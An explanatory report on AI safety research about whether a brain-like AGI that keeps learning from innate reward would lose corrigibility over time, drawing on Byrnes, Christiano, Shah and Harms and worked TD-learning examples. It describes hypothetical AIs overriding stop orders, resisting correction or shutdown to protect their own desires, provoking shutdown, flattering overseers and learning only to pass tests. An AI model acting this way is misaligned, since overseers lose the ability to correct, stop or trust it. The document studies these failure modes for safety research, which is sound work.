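# Drift of learned value functions under continual innate reward in brain-like AGI

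## Brain-like AGI and its two kinds of learning

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do the full range of human intellectual work. It would use the learning principles of the human brain and keep learning for as long as it ran. The idea is known in AI safety mainly through the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned safety researcher. He expects that someone will eventually build brain-like AGI, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to make such a machine care about people.

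Part of that problem is whether early success would last. Suppose the programmers succeed at first, and the young system willingly takes correction from the people in charge of it. Because the system learned its desires and never stops learning, years of reward for other things could make it stop accepting correction.

### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems by whether their parts "learn from scratch". He argues that the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum do, and calls them the Learning Subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. Its output is noise early in life and becomes useful through experience. He calls the rest, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. Its contents are innate products of evolution,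 such as getting goosebumps in the cold or a mouse running for cover when a dark blob expands overhead.

The Steering Subsystem also sends training signals to the Learning Subsystem, the most important of which is reward. A squirrel's cortex and a human's may run much the same algorithm. Byrnes suggests that squirrels come to care about burying nuts, and humans about social standing, because their brainstems reward different things.

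The Steering Subsystem has no direct access to what the Learning Subsystem knows. Debt, popularity and soy sauce are learned concepts, and a genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will store them. Yet people feel shame in front of a colleague they admire, so something must connect the learned concept to the innate reaction. A researcher writing in the magazine Asterisk describes the mechanism Byrnes proposes, a set of perhaps hundreds to thousands of circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one thing that the Steering Subsystem is about to do, such as trigger goosebumps or crying. The most important one here predicts how rewarding a thought will prove overall.

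An AGI on this plan would have the same two parts, but programmers would write the reward function instead of evolution. In the announcement *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes describes a "reward function slot" in the source code, into which the programmers can put whatever they like. Some drives, such as curiosity, may be necessary for intelligence. Others would copy the other innate human drives, including the social instincts that underlie guilt and loyalty. He expects those only if someone works out how they function and persuades developers to install them. Developers could also write drives that no animal has had, such as one to increase a company's bank balance, and he thinks that by default they will.

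His list of such unnatural drives includes one to do whatever the human supervisor wants, though he notes that no one knows how to implement it. The architecture makes this difficult because "what my supervisor wants" is a learned concept, so hardwired code has no ready way to identify it. Code could instead reward outward signs of obedience, but that invites specification gaming, in which a system scores well in ways its designers did not intend.

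The Asterisk writer, who is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details". Some anatomical evidence fits it. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if those regions produce many specific instincts. But Byrnes thinks most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would probably disagree with the theory, because they hold that the cortex has innate modules of its own. This dispute matters less for machines, because an engineer could combine a general learner with a fixed reward function whether or not evolution did the same.

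### How beliefs and desires change

The vocabulary for such a system comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. The *reward function* is the hardwired code that computes, moment by moment, how much innate reward the system receives. Programmers write this code, and the system's learning does not change it. The *value function* is a learned estimate of how much reward a situation, plan or thought will lead to. The *world-model* is everything the system has learned about how things are and what tends to follow from what. An *actor* comes up with plans and pursues them, and a *critic* uses the value function to score them.

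The actor proposes a plan, the world-model predicts what would probably happen, and the critic rates the result. If the rating is high, the system carries out the plan. Otherwise, the actor proposes another. The critic's ratings therefore play the role that desires play in a person, and the system "wants" something when its value function assigns that thing a high number.

Two kinds of learning happen at once in this loop, one that changes beliefs and one that changes desires. Someone who thought the capital of Australia was Sydney and learns that it is Canberra will answer a quiz question differently, but wants nothing new. If the same person goes rock climbing for the first time, out of politeness to a friend, and has a wonderful time, the thought of the climbing wall becomes appealing in a way it was not before. No fact about climbing would have produced that desire on its own. The two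 kinds of change can look alike from outside, because new beliefs also change behaviour. If the climber hears that the wall closes on Sundays, they may stay at home that day but still like climbing as much as before.

A brain-like AGI learns in two ways. It corrects its world-model whenever sensory input contradicts a prediction, and it corrects its value function whenever the reward differs from what that function predicted. Byrnes argues that no amount of the first kind of learning can substitute for the second. He gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. If its reward were fixed at zero, it would make random moves forever, no matter how much it could have learned about the game.

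The standard rule for the second kind is temporal-difference (TD) learning. In words: after each step, move the old estimate a little way towards the reward that just arrived plus the estimated value of whatever comes next. In symbols:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the present state, which in a brain-like AGI can be a thought or plan as well as a physical situation, and V(s) is its current estimated value. The arrow means "replace the left side with the right". The reward received on this step is r, and s′ (read "s prime") is the state that follows. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. Everything inside the square brackets is the reward prediction error, which measures how much better or worse things went than the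 critic predicted. The Asterisk writer notes that the activity of some dopamine neurons closely parallels this quantity, which is a large part of why people think brains do something similar.

In the climber example, suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and every estimate starts at zero. An hour on the wall brings a reward of 10, and nothing significant follows it. The value of being on the wall rises from 0 to 1 after the first visit, to 1.9 after the second and to 2.71 after the third, and with enough visits it settles near 10. The drive to the gym brings no reward. But on the second visit it leads to a state already worth 1, so its value rises from 0 to 0.09, and over many visits it approaches 9. In this way, value spreads backwards from things that bring reward to things that merely precede them, so a person can end up fond of the drive.

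The learning rule doesn't record why an estimate has its current value. It changes the estimate whenever the prediction error is nonzero, whether the value took years to build or arose last week.

### No separate training phase

The strongest AI systems of December 2026, large language models (LLMs) such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Astra 6.2, work differently. Their training begins with predicting enormous quantities of text. This stage still matters enough that OpenAI has published figures on improvements in its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, November 2026). Reinforcement learning then refines what the model learned from prediction. After release, the model can take in new information during a conversation, but its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, ordinarily don't change.

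A brain-like AGI would never finish learning. If it met a surprising fact at work, it would revise its world-model by the same process it had used in the laboratory two years earlier. The same goes for its value function. Byrnes compares a person who couldn't learn continually to a patient with complete anterograde amnesia, who can't form new lasting memories, and he considers continual learning essential to any brain-like AGI.

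Designers could slow the learning or stop parts of it. By default, though, the system would keep learning in the same way after deployment, even as its daily tasks changed. A safety test would therefore describe the system only as it was on the day of the test. Inspecting its internals closely would raise the same problem. Byrnes asks whether overseers would have to keep pausing the system to reanalyse its shifting desires, and whether a less careful competitor would overtake them while they did.

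People disagree about whether anyone will build brain-like AGI. In *My AGI safety research*, his latest annual review, published on 4 December, Byrnes (2026) keeps the threat model he has had since 2019. He believes that the power of human intelligence comes from a fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is "different from and more powerful than LLMs". The 2025 edition, from which he copied the list with minor updates, adds that nobody yet knows how the algorithm works, that someone will eventually reverse-engineer or reinvent it, and that superintelligence will follow. He tentatively guesses that this is 5 to 25 years away.

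According to the Asterisk writer, many researchers think a large enough language model needs neither continual learning nor a separate world-model, in which case Byrnes's picture of the brain has little to offer AI safety. Byrnes answers that LLMs cannot found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help, and that they cannot really work things out beyond what humans already know. The second claim now looks weaker than the first, because in November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Byrnes held the same view of LLMs in his December review, which came out after the proof.

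He also warns against extrapolating from LLMs to reinforcement-learning agents, which he considers a profoundly different class of algorithm. If he is right, a chatbot's behavior, good or bad, is weak evidence of how a brain-like AGI would behave.

### Corrigibility, and an order to stop

This disposition is called corrigibility, and two founding texts give the word different scope. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite a goal-directed agent's usual incentives to resist. Their formal work centred on a shutdown button. They looked for preferences that would make an agent switch off when someone pressed the button, neither prevent nor cause the press, and build the same behaviour into any successor. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

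Paul Christiano's 2017 essay, also titled *Corrigibility*, starts from what a person would want from a good assistant. Such a system would help its overseers find out whether they had built the right AI and fix it if they had not. It would also keep them informed, spare them unpleasant surprises, and leave them in effective control of their resources. Christiano thought this disposition would tend to repair its own flaws, forming a "broad basin of attraction". Accepting shutdown is only one part of corrigibility in this sense, so an assistant that always obeyed its off switch but buried unwelcome findings in an appendix would not qualify. From here on, this report uses "corrigibility" in Christiano's broader sense and treats resistance to shutdown as the extreme case of its absence.

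A brain-like research assistant has an innate curiosity drive, meaning that its reward function rewards it for resolving something that surprised it. It has also learned, from a good deal of early reward, to value being helpful to its overseer. One afternoon it is investigating an anomaly in some protein data, and resolving a new puzzle every few minutes, when the overseer tells it to stop and free the computers for a duller task. It can defer and give up the reward from the investigation, or it can override the instruction. Overriding could be as subtle as finishing one more analysis first, reading the instruction as applying to tomorrow, or making an artful case for carrying on. This is a conflict case if the innate reward for overriding exceeds the innate reward for deferring.

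The assistant's behaviour that afternoon depends on its critic's current estimates, which may favour helpfulness by a wide margin. It may stop at once. But the critic also learns from the rewards in each such episode, and the assistant could go through thousands of these episodes in its working life.

Byrnes thinks a curiosity drive is probably essential early on, when the system knows nothing and needs a push to explore. He cites the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which learning programs eventually won after researchers worked on curiosity. He suspects that programmers could turn the drive off later, because a capable system would seek out information anyway as a means to its other ends. That would still leave the bank-balance drive, or whatever else the developers had included to make the machine worth running, and an overseer's order to stop can conflict with any of those just as easily.

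## What it means for corrigibility to be stable

Suppose the research assistant has always stopped when told to, but after a month of unusually rewarding puzzles it begins to finish one more analysis first. It may notice the lapse, report it and go back to stopping at once, or the lapse may grow. Its corrigibility is stable if it goes back. In mathematics, a state that a system returns to is called an *attractor*, and the starting points from which it returns make up its *basin*. For a marble in a bowl, the attractor is the bottom and the basin is the area inside the rim, so the marble rolls back after a nudge unless the nudge carries it over the rim.

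Safety researchers often say that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, but they use the phrase for two different claims. Vaniver, a pseudonymous commenter, separated the two in a 2020 online discussion with Byrnes and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. The first is that corrigibility is a *stable attractor*, meaning that a corrigible system will notice and undo small changes that would make it less corrigible. The second is that the *basin is broad*, meaning that a partly corrigible system will help its designers make it fully corrigible, because it is trying to do what they want and they want this.

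Either claim could be true without the other. A fully corrigible system might stay that way, while a system with a slightly wrong version of corrigibility might keep that version just as firmly. For this reason, Vaniver described the broad-basin claim as the claim that corrigibility has no rival attractors nearby. Conversely, a young system might willingly help its designers perfect its corrigibility, then gradually lose it over years of experience. This second case is more worrying for a machine that never stops learning.

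### Christiano's argument

Christiano made the original case in *Corrigibility*. He had in mind an "act-based" agent, which does what its overseer would want in the short term and has no long-range project of its own. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent acts on its best estimate of what the overseer wants.
2. Overseers want to be able to correct the agent, and an agent can work this out easily. It needs no detailed theory of human values to predict that a person who presses the off button wants the machine off, or that people don't want it to lie to them.
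3. Even an agent with a distorted estimate can tell that the overseer would prefer a better one.
4. So when the agent helps to design its successor, it will aim for what the overseer really wants and won't preserve its own distorted version.

If Christiano is right, designers don't have to make an agent perfectly corrigible, because any agent that starts close enough will become so. Most goals lack this property, since an agent that wants slightly the wrong thing will ordinarily build successors that want the same thing. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, rather than on a balance beam. He thought corrigibility would also protect against gradual drift, since a system would keep trying to correct the drift as long as enough of its corrigibility survived.

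He called the argument "not at all formal" and granted that some small changes to a mind would still lead it away from corrigibility. He saw the designers' task as building agents whose likely changes were harmless. He also granted that if a system has to learn corrigibility, its corrigibility can't adequately protect against failures in that learning.

The fourth step is about changes that the agent helps choose. A brain-like AGI would choose few of the changes to its own desires, because its learning rule changes those desires whether or not the AGI or its overseer would approve.

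### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes would accept the basin claim if engineers had a perfect "corrigibility-meter" and training corrected the system each time the reading dropped. He agrees that the system would then become corrigible and stay so, however complicated it was. Training against a measured quantity reliably improves that quantity, which is why it is easy to keep a system good at prediction or at earning money.

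Nobody has a direct measure of corrigibility. It depends on why a system acts, and ordinary training signals score only what the system does. A system that defers because it wants to help gets the same score as one that defers because it is waiting for a better moment to rebel.

Without a way to measure corrigibility, the system has to keep itself corrigible. It must understand what corrigibility is, want to be corrigible, and monitor itself well enough to notice if it becomes less so. As the system learns, a new idea may distort its concept of corrigibility, make it care less about being corrigible, or weaken the monitoring that would have caught the other changes.

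He illustrated this with a story. An AI sincerely tries to do what its overseer wants, and it studies human psychology to serve her better. It comes to appreciate how much she loves her best friend and how devastated she would be if anything happened to him. Then it reads an argument, in a book on consciousness, that when she empathises with her friend, a small copy of him exists in her brain. Because the AI tends to adopt her attitudes, it starts to care about the friend for his own sake. One day it wonders what it would do if she ever tried to hurt him. The thought horrifies it, so it resolves to help her with everything except that. The AI is then no longer corrigible, even though the exception will probably never matter.

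In this story, the AI changed because of two books and an instinct that its designers would have been pleased with, not because anyone rewarded it for disobedience. Shah thought the AI falsely believed that the overseer's feelings about her friend would never change, and he pointed out that false beliefs can derail any goal. Byrnes disagreed, because if the AI had been sure that the overseer would always love her friend, it would have had no reason to make the exception. In his view, a new way of seeing the world had interacted with an existing instinct and slightly shifted the AI's goals. He admitted that he was arguing from a "made-up anthropomorphic story", and added that the case for the basin seemed to rest on one too.

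Byrnes's other example is a nearly corrigible AI. It always wants to do what its overseer wants, except that it refuses to cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. The overseer will probably never ask for anything that threatens the frogs, so the AI is corrigible in more than 99.9% of situations. But if she tries to remove the exception, the AI will work against her, because an AI without the exception might one day let the frogs die. Byrnes suggested that perhaps we should call this system 0% corrigible.

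The frog example shows a gap in Christiano's third step. An agent that is mistaken about what its overseer wants has a reason to welcome correction, since the mistake makes it worse at what it is trying to do. But if the agent has a separate desire, correction threatens that desire. Being "close" to corrigibility therefore helps only when the remaining error is a mistake about what the overseer wants. Rewards for curiosity or profit would give a brain-like AGI separate desires.

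### Shah's replies and his concession

Byrnes originally argued that a mind can change in perhaps a million different directions, and that for corrigibility to be an attractor, something has to pull the system back along every one of them. Shah answered that the same reasoning would show that no AI system could stay dangerous, or that 1 + 1 is not 2, since infinitely many wrong answers have to be ruled out. A single argument can cover any number of cases if they are alike. Most ways of handling a drinking glass would break it, yet the glasses in a typical house are intact because the people who handle them know what they are doing. Similarly, an intelligent AI that wanted to remain corrigible would not choose any of the changes that would undermine its corrigibility.

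Byrnes agreed that a million conditions would be no obstacle if a single reason ensured they were all met, but he didn't think anyone had found that reason. The comparison with glasses also works best for changes that the AI considers beforehand. Another participant argued that you would refuse a pill that made you slightly more willing to commit murder, even for a large reward, and that a sensible AI would be just as careful. Byrnes replied that ordinary experience comes with no such warning. He might read a newspaper article about a comatose patient, start thinking about consciousness, and end up finding murder a little less bad, at which point he wouldn't want to change back.

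Shah also expected goals to become more stable as a system became more intelligent. He compared a toddler surrounded by buttons that scramble its brain with an adult who knows what the buttons do and leaves them alone. Byrnes objected that a system might become clever enough to be dangerous before it became clever enough to keep its goals fixed, and that making it more capable would not reverse that order. He used himself as an example of human-level intelligence. He cared about reducing suffering and very much wanted to still care about it in ten years, but he had no idea how to guarantee that, even with full access to his own brain.

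The most important remark in this exchange for brain-like AGI was Shah's about continued training. He had assumed they were discussing small random edits to a neural network. If engineers instead kept training the network on an objective that didn't encourage corrigibility, he wrote, "certainly it won't stay corrigible".

A brain-like AGI is in that second situation for as long as it operates, because its reward function never stops training it. Without a corrigibility-meter, that function can't directly reward the disposition its overseers care about, and in conflict cases it rewards the opposite. So Shah's 2020 defence was not meant to cover a system like this one.

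Training by reward also does more damage than random edits of the same size. Suppose 10,000 updates each move a disposition by 0.001, in arbitrary units. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel out, and the typical total change is about 0.1. If they all point the same way, the total is 10. The effect of real rewards would fall in between, because deferring would often be rewarded and so strengthened, but cases where deferring conflicts with reward would weaken it each time.

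The push from innate reward also acts on the desire that is supposed to resist it. In Christiano's argument, the system repairs itself because it wants what its overseer wants. In a brain-like AGI, that desire is an entry in the value function, and the learning rule can lower it like any other. The system might still protect itself by foreseeing which experiences would change it and avoiding them. Otherwise, whether it stays corrigible depends on how strong the push is compared with the repair.

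### A toy model of push and repair

The equation below was made up for this report to illustrate that contest and is not based on data.

dc/dt = c(1 − c)(c − 0.2) − e

Here c is the strength of the system's disposition to defer, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and dc/dt is its rate of change. The part before the minus sign represents self-repair. It is positive when c is between 0.2 and 1, so a weakened disposition recovers. Below 0.2 it is negative, because too little of the disposition remains to repair the rest, and c falls to 0 and stays there. The term e is the steady push from reward towards overriding.

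With no push, the system rests at c = 1, and its basin of attraction extends down to c = 0.2. If an upsetting experience lowers c to 0.3, c returns to 1.

When e is 0.05, the resting point moves to about 0.93 and the edge of the basin to about 0.41. The system then has a *shifted disposition*, meaning that it settles at slightly less than full corrigibility and stays there, like an assistant that occasionally finishes one more analysis before it stops. It also has a *shrunken basin*, so after a disturbance that lowers c to 0.3, the disposition now decays to nothing instead of recovering. Overseers could discover the shift by watching the system's ordinary behavior, but they would learn much less about the basin that way, because two systems can behave almost identically at rest and differ greatly in how large a disturbance they can survive.

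Doubling the push to 0.1 lowers the resting point to about 0.78 and raises the edge to about 0.63, so even a modest knock can now push the disposition below the edge. At roughly 0.105 the two points meet, and above that the basin vanishes and the disposition falls to zero from any starting strength, even without a knock.

The decline can be hard to see while it is happening. If e is 0.11 and the system starts at full strength, c spends more than 60% of the time it takes to decline between 0.8 and 0.6, where push and repair almost cancel. An overseer who measured c then might well conclude that the system had stabilized. If engineers remove the push while c is still at 0.3, the system recovers by itself, but once c is below 0.2, it is too late for removing the push to work.

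The equation assumes that there is some self-repair, which Byrnes doubts. If repair is half as strong, the basin vanishes at half the push, about 0.053. If there is no repair, any steady push will eventually bring c to zero. The equation also keeps e constant, whereas the push on a real system would depend on how often conflict cases arose and how much reward was at stake in them.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

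One response is to remove the competing push. In *0. CAST* (2024), short for "Corrigibility as Singular Target", Max Harms argues that designers should make corrigibility the AI's only goal. Such an AI would fetch coffee or work on a cure for cancer because the people in charge had told it to, and it would drop either task as soon as they changed their minds.

Harms's reason is that an AI with nearly any goal will protect that goal. An AI that cared 60% about making paperclips and 40% about making staples would keep both desires, since losing either would mean getting less of what it currently wants. If designers combine corrigibility with some other goal, the AI has a motive to defend the other goal against its overseers. Harms thinks corrigibility is almost the only useful goal that an AI would not protect in this way. He therefore expects an almost corrigible AI to help people make it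 fully corrigible, and he describes this as an attractor basin.

In Harms's account, the basin depends on people, because almost-corrigible systems become truly corrigible "by being modified by their creators". A commenter elsewhere compared corrigibility to a space probe that accepts software updates by radio. Engineers on the ground can fix almost anything about the probe, including the programming language it accepts, until they send an update that stops it from receiving more. The probe does not repair itself between transmissions. Overseers of a brain-like AGI would correct it from time to time, but its value function would change continually.

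Harms also acknowledged an opposing force. Corrigibility may be "anti-natural", meaning that it conflicts with how goal-directed agents work, in which case almost-corrigible AIs might learn to be less corrigible over time. He wrote that he didn't know which force would be stronger. A year later, Potham and Harms (2025) turned the proposal into a research plan for large pretrained models in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*. They present the attractor as a hypothesis and list resistance to goal drift and the erosion of corrigibility over long periods of operation among the things still to test.

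In November 2025 Harms published a list of serious flaws in his own work. His mathematical definition of corrigibility turned out to reward an AI for ruining the universe. He also came to think that the picture of a basin made the plan look easier than it was, because it confuses how close a mind is to being fully corrigible with how similar it is inside to a mind that is. An almost corrigible mind may need very large internal changes to become fully corrigible. Perhaps, for instance, neural networks can come close to perfect corrigibility, but reaching it would require an entirely different kind of machine. Harms still thinks corrigibility is the best available target if people insist on building AGI, though he would prefer that they wait.

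Learning moves a system through the second arrangement by making small changes to its parameters. So even a smooth slope towards corrigibility in the first arrangement would offer little reassurance about a brain-like AGI unless small updates followed that slope.

Jeremy Gillen, who had persuaded Harms on this point, makes a related criticism in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He compares the problem to building a new type of cargo ship with only a lake to test it on. The builders can find and fix every leak that appears on the lake, but the ship must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and more lake tests won't show how rusted bolts behave in a storm. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has completed ten large research projects, learned a great deal from them, and thought hard about its own motives. Gillen expects engineers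 to fix the problems they can see and then run out of evidence, and some of their fixes may only have taught the system to pass the tests.

A reader asked why the AI couldn't report such problems as it began to encounter them. Gillen agreed that it sometimes could, for example if it gradually realised that it knew more than its overseer, but he thought most changes of this sort would be sudden. Another reader compared the AI to religious believers, who often lose their faith gradually, so that a pastor has time to intervene. Gillen thought this was a decent comparison. It may suit brain-like AGI better than his own examples, since reward usually changes values in small steps, and a system that still mostly wanted correction could report the early changes.

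Harms's proposal has a more basic difficulty in this architecture. A brain-like AGI with curiosity or profit in its reward function would end up with a mixture of goals, which Harms warns against. To produce only corrigibility, programmers would need a reward function that measured corrigibility, and Byrnes said nobody had such a measure.

### Byrnes's verdict in 2026

Byrnes returned to the subject in July 2026 in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, parts of which are dialogues between an imagined optimist and pessimist. When the optimist brings up the basin of attraction, the pessimist doesn't see how it applies to brain-like AGI and calls the whole idea "wishful thinking". The optimist drops the matter. Byrnes then concludes in his own voice that aiming for corrigibility in Christiano's sense seems "strictly worse and harder" than his preferred plan, which is to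 build an AGI that loves working out the truth and telling people about it, even when they don't want to hear it.

The pessimist's remark comes without an argument, so it adds little to the case that Byrnes made in 2020. The dialogue gives more detail about why corrigibility would be hard to instil in the first place. An AGI motivated by people's immediate approval will flatter them, and one motivated by their eventual approval will try to brainwash them. An AGI that takes pride in being helpful would still tend to tell people what they want to hear, because most people don't find it helpful when someone keeps pressing a disagreement. In each case, reward would draw the system towards something that only resembles corrigibility, so a basin of attraction could exist but lead to the wrong motivation.

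Byrnes's own plan also depends on a system that keeps its values while it learns. He tentatively suggests that we can trust the AGI to use foresight to preserve the values it cares about. Shah told him something similar in 2020, and Byrnes replied that a system might try its best to keep its goals and still fail. If foresight can protect an AGI's pride in its honesty, it might also protect a wish to be corrected, but someone would first have to work out how to give the AGI that wish.

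## How reward updates change the value of deferring

The toy model of push and repair represented the push from reward as a single number, e. In a working system, that push would be many small corrections to the value function. Following them one at a time shows how quickly deference could fade, and under what conditions it wouldn't fade at all.

### A conflict case, worked through

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not measurements. The research assistant keeps meeting the same situation: it is partway through a rewarding analysis, and the overseer tells it to stop. Its critic holds one value for each option, Q(defer) and Q(override), where Q is the usual symbol for the value of taking a particular action in a particular situation. The assistant picks the option with the higher value, receives a reward r, and updates the value of the option it picked:

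Q ← Q + 0.1(r − Q)

This is the TD rule with a learning rate of 0.1. It has no term for the value of the next state because, in this simplified case, the episode ends as soon as the reward arrives.

During training, the overseers rewarded deferring generously, and Q(defer) reached 1. Once the assistant is deployed, deferring earns only 0.2, perhaps because the trainers who praised it for stopping have moved on. Overriding earns an average of 1 because of the curiosity drive, after subtracting any penalties when the overseer notices.

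Each deferral moves Q(defer) a tenth of the way from its current value to 0.2. The gap between them starts at 0.8 and shrinks by 10% every time, so after n deferrals:

Q(defer) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ

That gives 0.92 after one deferral, 0.72 after four, 0.63 after six and 0.58 after seven.

Whether the assistant keeps deferring depends on how Q(defer) compares with Q(override). Suppose Q(override) is already 0.6, even though the assistant has never disobeyed an order. Carrying on with an analysis has brought reward thousands of times in its ordinary work, and the network may well give some of that learned value to carrying on against instructions. The assistant then defers seven times in a row, so an overseer who watched only those episodes would see no disobedience. By the eighth order, Q(defer) has fallen to 0.58, and the assistant overrides. The reward of 1 raises Q(override) to 0.64, and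 after ten overrides it reaches 0.86. Q(defer) stays at 0.58 because the assistant no longer defers.

Stronger initial training would delay the switch surprisingly little. If Q(defer) had begun at 10 instead of 1, the assistant would have switched after 31 deferrals instead of 7, because the gap shrinks by the same percentage with each deferral, however large it is. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 would have delayed the switch until after 69 deferrals.

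If instead nothing has generalised from ordinary work and Q(override) is 0, Q(defer) falls as before but levels off at 0.2, so the assistant goes on deferring for ever. It never learns that overriding gives five times as much reward. This stability lasts only while the assistant never tries overriding, but reinforcement-learning programs usually *explore*, meaning they sometimes take an action they don't currently rate highest in case it turns out to be better. Once Q(defer) is close to 0.2, three overrides change the assistant's preference by raising Q(override) to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.27. If it overrides at random in 1% of episodes, the third override will come after about 300 episodes on average.

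Now suppose the programmers raise the reward for deferring to 1.2. Starting from the trained values, Q(defer) rises from 1 towards 1.2, while Q(override) can never exceed 1, so the assistant never comes to prefer overriding. Even if it starts out preferring to override, it learns to prefer deferring if it tries deferring often enough. With Q(defer) at 0 and Q(override) at 0.6, the assistant would begin by overriding every order, and Q(override) would approach 1. After 18 deferrals, whether they happened by chance or the overseers imposed them, Q(defer) would exceed 1 and the assistant would prefer to defer.

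Early training in corrigibility sets only the system's starting values, which determine what happens at first and how long it lasts. The rewards and the amount of exploration determine where the system ends up. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues more generally that learning makes an AGI's desires "an ever-closer match to the reward function". He also notes that an experience the system never has can't change its desires, so a system with foresight might avoid some experiences to keep its desires from changing.

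### The price of accepting shutdown

In that example, an order to stop cost the assistant one episode's reward. A permanent shutdown would cost it everything it could have earned afterwards. Suppose a system earns 0.1 per step and would otherwise run for ever, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. The reward it gives up by shutting down is worth:

0.1 + 0.099 + 0.09801 + … = 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10

If programmers use a one-off reward to make the system prefer accepting the shutdown, that reward must be greater than 10, which is as much as the system earns in 100 steps of work. In general, the one-off reward must exceed c/(1 − γ), where c is the reward the system gives up per step.

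The discounted reward that the system would lose by accepting shutdown depends heavily on γ, which sets how much weight it gives to future reward. The loss would be 1 with γ at 0.9 and 100 with γ at 0.999. Developers who want an AGI to carry out long projects have a reason to push γ towards 1, which would increase this loss.

If the same system is told to spend ten steps on a task that earns nothing, it loses about 0.96 by complying, roughly a tenth of what it would lose by shutting down. A reward of 2 for compliance would therefore be enough to make it take on any number of dull tasks, but far too little to make it accept being switched off for good. Overseers who judged it by its record with everyday instructions could be badly mistaken about whether it would accept shutdown.

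A one-off reward of more than 10 causes the opposite problem. At 11, the system gets more reward from being shut down than from working, so it has a reason to provoke its overseers into pressing the button. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would neither prevent the press nor cause it, which here would require a reward of exactly 10. Stuart Armstrong proposed "compensatory rewards" along these lines in 2015. But the right amount would change as the system learned. If it discovered a way to get 0.2 per step, a one-off reward of 10 would make up for only half of what it would lose by being shut down.

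A system can't learn by trial and error what it would lose from a permanent shutdown, because it has no later steps in which to apply the lesson. It would have to work that out beforehand, by planning.

### Drift from unrelated learning

So far, each option has had its own value, which only the rewards for choosing that option could change. A brain-like AGI would instead store its values in a network whose parameters are shared across many situations. When it adjusts those parameters after one experience, it also changes its estimates for unrelated situations.

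The value of deferring could drift in two ways. In *reward-directed drift*, the assistant defers, receives less reward than it predicted, and lowers its estimate of that value. In *interference*, the assistant learns something about proteins, and this changes the estimate as a side effect, even though nobody has given the assistant an order.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, derive an approximate formula for the size of this side effect. With the learning rate written out, it is:

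change in value elsewhere ≈ α × k × δ

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the reward prediction error in the situation the system is learning from. The number k measures how much the two estimates rely on the same parameters. It is the dot product of their gradients, which list how strongly each estimate responds to each parameter. If k is zero, the second estimate does not change. If k is positive, the two estimates move together, and if it is negative, they move in opposite directions. For example, with α at 0.1, k at −0.2 and δ at 1, one better-than-expected result in the protein data lowers the value of deferring by 0.02.

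The same mechanism could have produced the 0.6 that undid deference in the worked example. Engineers tend to call its wanted effects generalisation and its unwanted effects interference. They couldn't simply remove it without making the assistant learn to defer separately for every new kind of order. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, found that TD learning tends to produce networks with little interference but also too little generalisation. If that held for a brain-like AGI, unrelated lessons would disturb its deference less, but its training in deference would also carry over less to unfamiliar orders.

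Reward-directed drift moves each estimate towards the reward that the system actually receives. Interference can push the value of deferring up or down, depending on how the network happens to store things. Many such pushes would partly cancel, unless most of the assistant's daily work pushed in the same direction. Raising the reward for deferring to 1.2 reverses the reward-directed drift in the example, but it wouldn't stop interference, so unrelated learning could still lower the value of deferring between orders. Frequent orders would help to repair this damage, but it could build up if orders were rare.

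### Policy churn

The best-known measurements of this effect come from programs that learned to play Atari games. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied two of these programs, DoubleDQN and R2D2. They compared each program's network with a copy from one update earlier, using game situations stored in the program's memory, and counted how often the top-rated action had changed. On average, a single update changed it in about 9% of situations for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. Each DoubleDQN update used only 32 remembered moments of play.

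The researchers named this *policy churn*. If each update changes the preferred action in about 10% of situations, a program that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action in each situation about a million times. In the game Pong, each update still changed about 5% of the preferred actions late in training, when the program's performance had stopped improving and was arguably perfect. In a survey by the researchers, more than 50 practitioners guessed how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of situations. Their median guess was 1,000, when the measured answer was about one.

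Churn stayed high when the researchers held the training data fixed, and also when they replaced TD learning with a method that learns directly from the rewards that followed, so neither changing data nor TD learning was responsible. It fell sharply when they restricted learning to a simple linear function. They concluded that churn probably requires both noisy updates and a non-linear network in which any update can change its output in every situation.

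These percentages don't measure the chance that an AGI will change its mind about obeying. In many Atari situations the choice of action hardly matters, and the programs played well despite the churn. Churn was also lower when the best action led the second-best by a wider margin, so a strong preference for deferring should be harder to reverse. In the worked example, though, reward-directed drift shrinks that margin from 1 to 0.2 when Q(override) is 0. Reward could thus shrink the margin until a chance fluctuation produced the first override.

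This matters because deference in that case depended on the assistant never trying the alternative. Schaul and colleagues found that churn is a form of exploration. DoubleDQN often learned well after they switched off its deliberate random moves, but in most games its performance collapsed when they also removed the churn from its behaviour. So programmers who wanted to stop an AGI from ever trying disobedience would have to do more than switch off its random actions.

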